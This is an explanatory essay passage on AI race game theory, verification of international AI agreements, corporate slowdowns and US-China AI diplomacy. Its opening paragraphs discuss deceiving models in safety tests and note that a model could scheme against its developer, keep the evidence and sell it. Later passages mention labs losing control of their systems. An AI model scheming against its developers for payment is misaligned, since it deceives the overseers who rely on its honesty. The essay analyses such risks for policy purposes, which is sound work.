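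Developers could make their offers more believable by marking genuine ones with a tag never used in tests. Lukas Finnveden of Redwood Research and two colleagues have proposed that companies adopt such a policy and compensate models they have deceived for safety tests. The drawback is that researchers rely on deception in many of those tests. If they stopped deceiving models altogether, they would lose a way to find out which are misaligned.

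Payments could also encourage the behavior they are meant to expose. If a company paid $5,000 for each piece of evidence that a model had schemed against it, a model could scheme, keep the evidence and sell it. The company could avoid this by paying only for evidence of schemes that began before it announced the offer, if it could tell when they began.

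## Can competitors in AI hold each other to restraint?

A developer that waited until it could tell an honest model from a scheming one would give its rivals time to overtake it. Companies and governments often give this as their reason for not slowing down. Whether it is a good reason depends on which game they are playing, and people who have modeled the race disagree about which game it is.

### The RAND model

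Flood and Dresher devised the prisoner's dilemma at RAND, and researchers there have since applied it to the AI race. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries trying to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most or all work of economic or military importance.

Each country chooses once between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that puts less effort into reducing risks. Exactly one country will develop AGI and receive a payoff of A, while the other receives B. At equal speed, each has an even chance of developing it. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to *x*. If either accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by *c*, which stands for the added danger of misuse, loss of control or war.

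Suppose A is 10, B is 2 and *x* is 25%. The table shows a country's average payoff for two values of *c*.

| | *c* = 1 | *c* = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| **It accelerates alone** | 7 | 5 |
| **Both keep the baseline pace** | 6 | 6 |
| **Both accelerate** | 5 | 3 |
| **Only the other country accelerates** | 3 | 1 |

Accelerating alone raises a country's chance of winning from 50% to 75%. Winning is worth 8 more than losing, so the better odds are worth 2. When *c* is 1, they outweigh the danger, and the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. When *c* is 3, they don't, and the countries are in a stag hunt, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game. In general, the race is a prisoner's dilemma if

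(0.5 − *x*)(A − B) > *c*.

Joint acceleration is an equilibrium in both cases, because once one country accelerates, both lose *c* whether or not the other accelerates too. At *c* = 3, a country should therefore keep the baseline pace only if it is at least two-thirds sure that its rival will do the same. At *c* = 10, it needs to be only 20% sure.

This assumes that a second accelerating country adds no danger, which Abraham and colleagues acknowledge may be wrong. Suppose the danger reduced each country's payoff by 1 if one country accelerated and by 4 if both did. A country with an accelerating rival would then get 3 by holding back and 2 by accelerating too, so it should hold back.

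In the model, both countries also have the same beliefs. A government that puts *c* at 1 will accelerate whatever its rival does. A rival that knows this should accelerate too, even if it puts *c* at 3, so one confident government is enough to start a race.

A later RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), is more pessimistic. It starts from a single-round prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China would grow fastest by cooperating but sabotage each other in equilibrium.

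### Racing or not building at all

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* compares racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, with not building it at all. If nobody builds it, each side gets 0. Otherwise the winner gains W and the loser loses W, unless the winner loses control of its system, which happens with probability *q*. In that case each side loses D. A side that races alone therefore gets (1 − *q*)W − *q*D on average. This is below 0 when *q* is above W/(W + D), and the race is then a stag hunt. If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10%.

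The essay partly replies to the writer Hunter Ash, who argued that restraint makes sense only if the chance of catastrophe is well above 50%. That is true only for a leader who thinks catastrophe is less bad than winning is good. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Elon Musk have both put the risk at 10% or more, so by their own estimates they may already be in a stag hunt.

Even so, a side that holds back has to be fairly sure that its rival will too. With catastrophe nine times as bad as winning is good, the requirement is:

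| Chance of losing control | Game | Confidence needed in the other side |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Prisoner's dilemma | No level is enough |
| 11% | Stag hunt | 90% |
| 20% | Stag hunt | 44% |
| 50% | Stag hunt | 11% |

According to the essay, fear of losing can't turn the stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma, because a country that races alone can't lose to its rival. But this fear makes holding back riskier. If losing were three times as bad as winning is good, the confidence needed to hold back at a 20% risk would rise from 44% to 62%.

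In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, the law professors Martin and Kelly (2026) also argue that mutual restraint on the most advanced AI is the rational choice for each state. In either model above, this holds only if each state thinks racing alone is a bad bet and expects the other to hold back. A Fortune essay by Boris Babic and Brian Wong (2026) compares AI competition to a stag hunt too, but part of the prize is just avoiding the mistakes rivals make when they overestimate each other. Countries could cooperate on that without giving up the race.

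The disagreement is mostly about how winning compares with catastrophe. People who see a prisoner's dilemma tend to assume that the winner takes everything and keeps it. If the loser could soon catch up, so that A was 7 and B was 5 in the RAND model, the better odds would be worth only 0.5, and the race would be a stag hunt even at *c* = 1. People who see a stag hunt assume that leaders would regard catastrophe as much worse than winning is good. One reader of the essay doubted this, because a leader might expect the winning AI to prevent death from old age. Nobody can measure the chance of losing control, so two governments could reasonably conclude from the same evidence that they are in different games.

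### Time to respond

A race lasts for years, so the two countries can react to each other. In the repeated version of the RAND model, they choose a pace in each round, and the game ends when AGI arrives. Suppose both play grim trigger and *c* is 1. A country that secretly accelerates has better odds of winning only until the other notices and accelerates too. But it bears the full loss of 1, because AGI will then arrive in a race no matter who builds it. Since the better odds are worth 2, cheating is worthwhile only if AGI has more than a 50% chance of arriving before the other country responds.

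If AGI has a 30% chance of arriving in any given year, a country that would catch its rival cheating within a year can safely keep to the agreement. If detection takes two years, AGI has a 51% chance (1 − 0.7²) of arriving before the cheating is discovered, which makes cheating slightly the better choice.

The annual chance will probably also rise as the technology improves. Once it passes 50%, even detection within a year is too slow. Rivals who expect to reach that point soon have less reason to cooperate now, much as they would if they knew which round was the last.

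Abraham and colleagues also include what each country earns from ordinary AI progress while it waits. These earnings can help an agreement last if careful development is more profitable, but companies often make more money by moving fast. Even a small steady profit from accelerating can undo an agreement that the fear of catastrophe would otherwise sustain. At a 30% annual chance and with detection within a year, the agreement in this example would fail if accelerating earned a country more than about 0.17 extra a year.

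People disagree about whether a close race makes restraint easier. An article in Lawfare argues that the closer two powers are, the more sense a truce makes, since both would get transformative AI at about the same time and neither could dominate the other. But Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, argued in 2024 that any agreement would be unstable in a tight race, because either side could abandon it, pull ahead and win. Both arguments have some force. A truce between close rivals preserves more of what each has, but a brief period of cheating is also more likely to decide the outcome, so the rivals need to detect it sooner.

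An AI treaty also differs from a nuclear one in what each side can do about a violation. Under New START, both countries kept enough warheads to retaliate at once. Ash argues that building a superintelligence amounts to using it, so a country that had kept its promise not to build one would have nothing to retaliate with. This is a good reason not to rely on nuclear history, but it is weaker if the violator would need months or years to turn its AI into a military advantage, because the other side could use that time to respond.

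### What inspectors could check

In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) argues that a safety pact doesn't require trust, but that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is also constrained. She proposes shared warning signs and brakes that the parties can enforce.

Much of the work on verification concerns the computing power that developers use to train a model. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose that a coalition led by the United States and China restrict the scale of training and dangerous research, while people keep access to current AI. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also uses limits on training as its test case. An agreement might ideally require developers to show that their systems are safe, but researchers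 don't yet understand AI safety well enough for such a rule to work.

Inspectors would have to establish that nobody is training a forbidden model anywhere. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) lists proving such a negative among the main challenges. Suppose a country has 5 million advanced chips and a forbidden training run needs 100,000. Inspectors who had accounted for 97% of the chips still couldn't rule out a secret run, because 150,000 would be missing. If better training methods halved the requirement every year, a run would need only 12,500 chips after three years, and inspectors would have to account for more than 99.75% of the country's chips.

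Counting chips is therefore unlikely to be enough by itself. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) adds records that are hard to falsify, hardware that can confirm how a developer used it, and protection for employees who report violations. It warns that developers' own reports can't replace outside checks.

Choussat and Khoja (2026), in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, think the two countries could start without new technology by giving auditors comprehensive access to the major AI companies. This could work well for well-known companies, but it wouldn't reveal a secret government laboratory. Auditors might also learn how to copy a rival's models, which is the same conflict between transparency and security that made Saddam Hussein keep inspectors out of his palaces.

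Martin and Kelly are also optimistic, arguing in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026) that governments can constrain the development and release of frontier AI in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. Shih, Song and colleagues, a group of Chinese and Western researchers, are more cautious in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (2026). They explain how to turn broad goals into specific, checkable claims, and discuss methods based on oversight, technical proof and computing infrastructure. Some of these methods are much more mature than others, and they call for further testing with public authorities and companies.

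Others think a treaty would be a trap. A paper published by the National Institute for Public Policy in the United States (NIPP, 2026) argues that China favors AI arms control because it is behind and intends to cheat. According to the paper, American courts would make American companies obey the treaty, while the Communist Party would make sure Chinese companies did not. The paper compares this to German violations of the Treaty of Versailles and to Soviet arms control.

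The difference between the two legal systems is a problem because it could make cheating easier to hide in China. But a country that is behind also has an honest reason to want a limit on the leader. The Soviet Union broke some of its promises, yet the United States still gained from treaties it could verify. If NIPP is right about China's intentions, the United States should refuse any limit that doesn't come with strong inspections.

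### How the leader could reassure the others

If there is no treaty and the United States pulls ahead, its rivals might attack first for fear that it will use powerful AI to destroy them as independent states. This is the commitment problem that can push a declining state into war.

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) discuss how the United States could convince its rivals that it wouldn't do this. One method is to make a promise that it would suffer for breaking. For example, American leaders could publicly pledge to respect other countries' sovereignty, so that breaking the pledge would damage their reputation. The United States could also try to make such an attack difficult or impossible for itself, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee.

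Promises are hard to trust here for two reasons. A government that planned to attack could make the same pledge, wait until it had overwhelming power and then break it, because the gains might far outweigh any loss of reputation. American voters might not even punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary. And a government that is sincere today may have different leaders or aims by the time it has the power to break its pledge.

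Patell and Guest think reassurance is still feasible if rivals are uncertain about what the United States can do. Suppose a rival would lose 100 if the United States destroyed it and 20 if it started a war that prevented this. The rival should start the war if it thinks the chance of being destroyed is above 20%. If it sees a 60% chance that AI can give any country the power to destroy a rival, a 60% chance that the United States will get that power and a 60% chance that the United States would then use it, the overall chance is about 22%. The United States can prevent the war by lowering the rival's estimate that it would use the power from 60% to 55%. If the rival were certain about the other two, the United States would have to lower that estimate to below 20%.

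Patell and Guest also discuss writing respect for sovereignty into the documents that specify how AI models should behave, and changing who in government may use the most powerful systems and how. These measures need no major technical breakthrough, but a rival would struggle to verify that the United States had not secretly kept another model without such limits. More speculative ideas include defenses against AI attack and systems that automatically lose their abilities.

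Private companies also affect how rivals see a government. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, which built the Go-playing program AlphaGo, as an extension of American state power. So even if the US government had no plans to use a company's AI against China, it might still need to convince China of this.

### When companies slow down together

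AI companies often say they can't slow down because of China. Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, suspects they feel more pressure from each other. A company that slows down alone may lose customers and staff to its competitors, even if all the companies would prefer to slow down together.

On July 28, 2026, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies called on the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately pace AI development. According to Choussat and Khoja, OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the message after months of security scares and incidents in which they lost control of their systems. The employees were asking for the ability to slow down, which is easier to agree on than an actual slowdown.

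On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They claimed that public support from the companies' leaders for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors, the Associated Press reported. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that safety work didn't need to wait for one.

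The subscribers' concern is reasonable, because they rely on competition for better and cheaper products. Companies that agreed to delay new models could sell the old ones for longer, and might call this caution. But competition on speed doesn't protect people from a dangerous model, and may put them in more danger. Whether a joint slowdown is collusion therefore depends on its terms. An agreement to share safety test results does customers little harm, whereas an agreement on prices or on the release dates of ordinary products could harm them a great deal.

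In November, the US Chamber of Commerce published antitrust experts' views on an exemption from antitrust law. Most opposed a formal exemption but wanted regulators to give companies guidance. Guidance would be enough for companies that want to share safety research but fear a lawsuit. Neither guidance nor an exemption would make companies slow down if they preferred to race. Only a law that applied to all of them could remove the advantage of going faster, and it would still leave foreign competitors free to race.

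### What governments wrote down

The United States and China had gone two years without official talks on AI safety when their leaders met in Beijing in May 2026. China announced an AI dialogue as a formal result of that meeting, but Washington issued no matching statement, according to the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

The US and Chinese governments published matching commitments on AI after Xi Jinping visited Washington in September, but none of them limits what either country may build. Each government promised a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another exchange by November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts, and Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reports the same commitments.

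An incident channel can still be useful. Suppose an AI system attacks a Chinese power company from a server in the United States. China would want to know whether the American government had ordered the attack or a company had lost control of its system. A quick, truthful explanation could keep China from retaliating for an accident. But a government that had ordered the attack could also call it an accident, so China would need some way to check the explanation.

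Trump and Xi seem to disagree about how dangerous AI is. ChinaTechNews.com's *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) reports that Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi says that people must keep the technology under control. If these statements reflect what they believe, then under the RAND model, Trump's confidence could be enough to keep both countries racing.

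Beijing has its own suspicions. Thorbecke reports that a social media account affiliated with Chinese state television warned that safety talks could become another attempt to hold back China's technology. She argues that the two governments should keep the talks separate from their economic disputes. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) expects China to reject any deal that leaves it permanently in second place. He therefore wants the United States ready to use "the threat of throttling" to encourage a mutual deal. Threatening to hold China back might make it more willing to sign, but would also support the suspicion that the talks are meant to contain it.

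Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. They agreed to set "minimum guardrails" for AI and discussed superintelligence without defining it, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Just before the meeting, the United States tightened its limits on exports of advanced AI chips to China.

The next day, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two leaders had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements that followed the talks. Without a text, the two sides can't easily settle what they promised. Human involvement could mean that an officer approves every target, or only that someone approves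 the operation as a whole. Even a written promise would be hard to check, because satellites couldn't show which rule an army was following.

Britain wants to bring in more countries. On November 30, Prime Minister Andy Burnham's office announced that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on keeping humans in control of AI. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. Many governments could sign a statement supporting human oversight without changing anything they do. Disclosure and independent checks would do more to help rivals hold each other to restraint, but they would require governments and companies to reveal more of what they want to keep secret.
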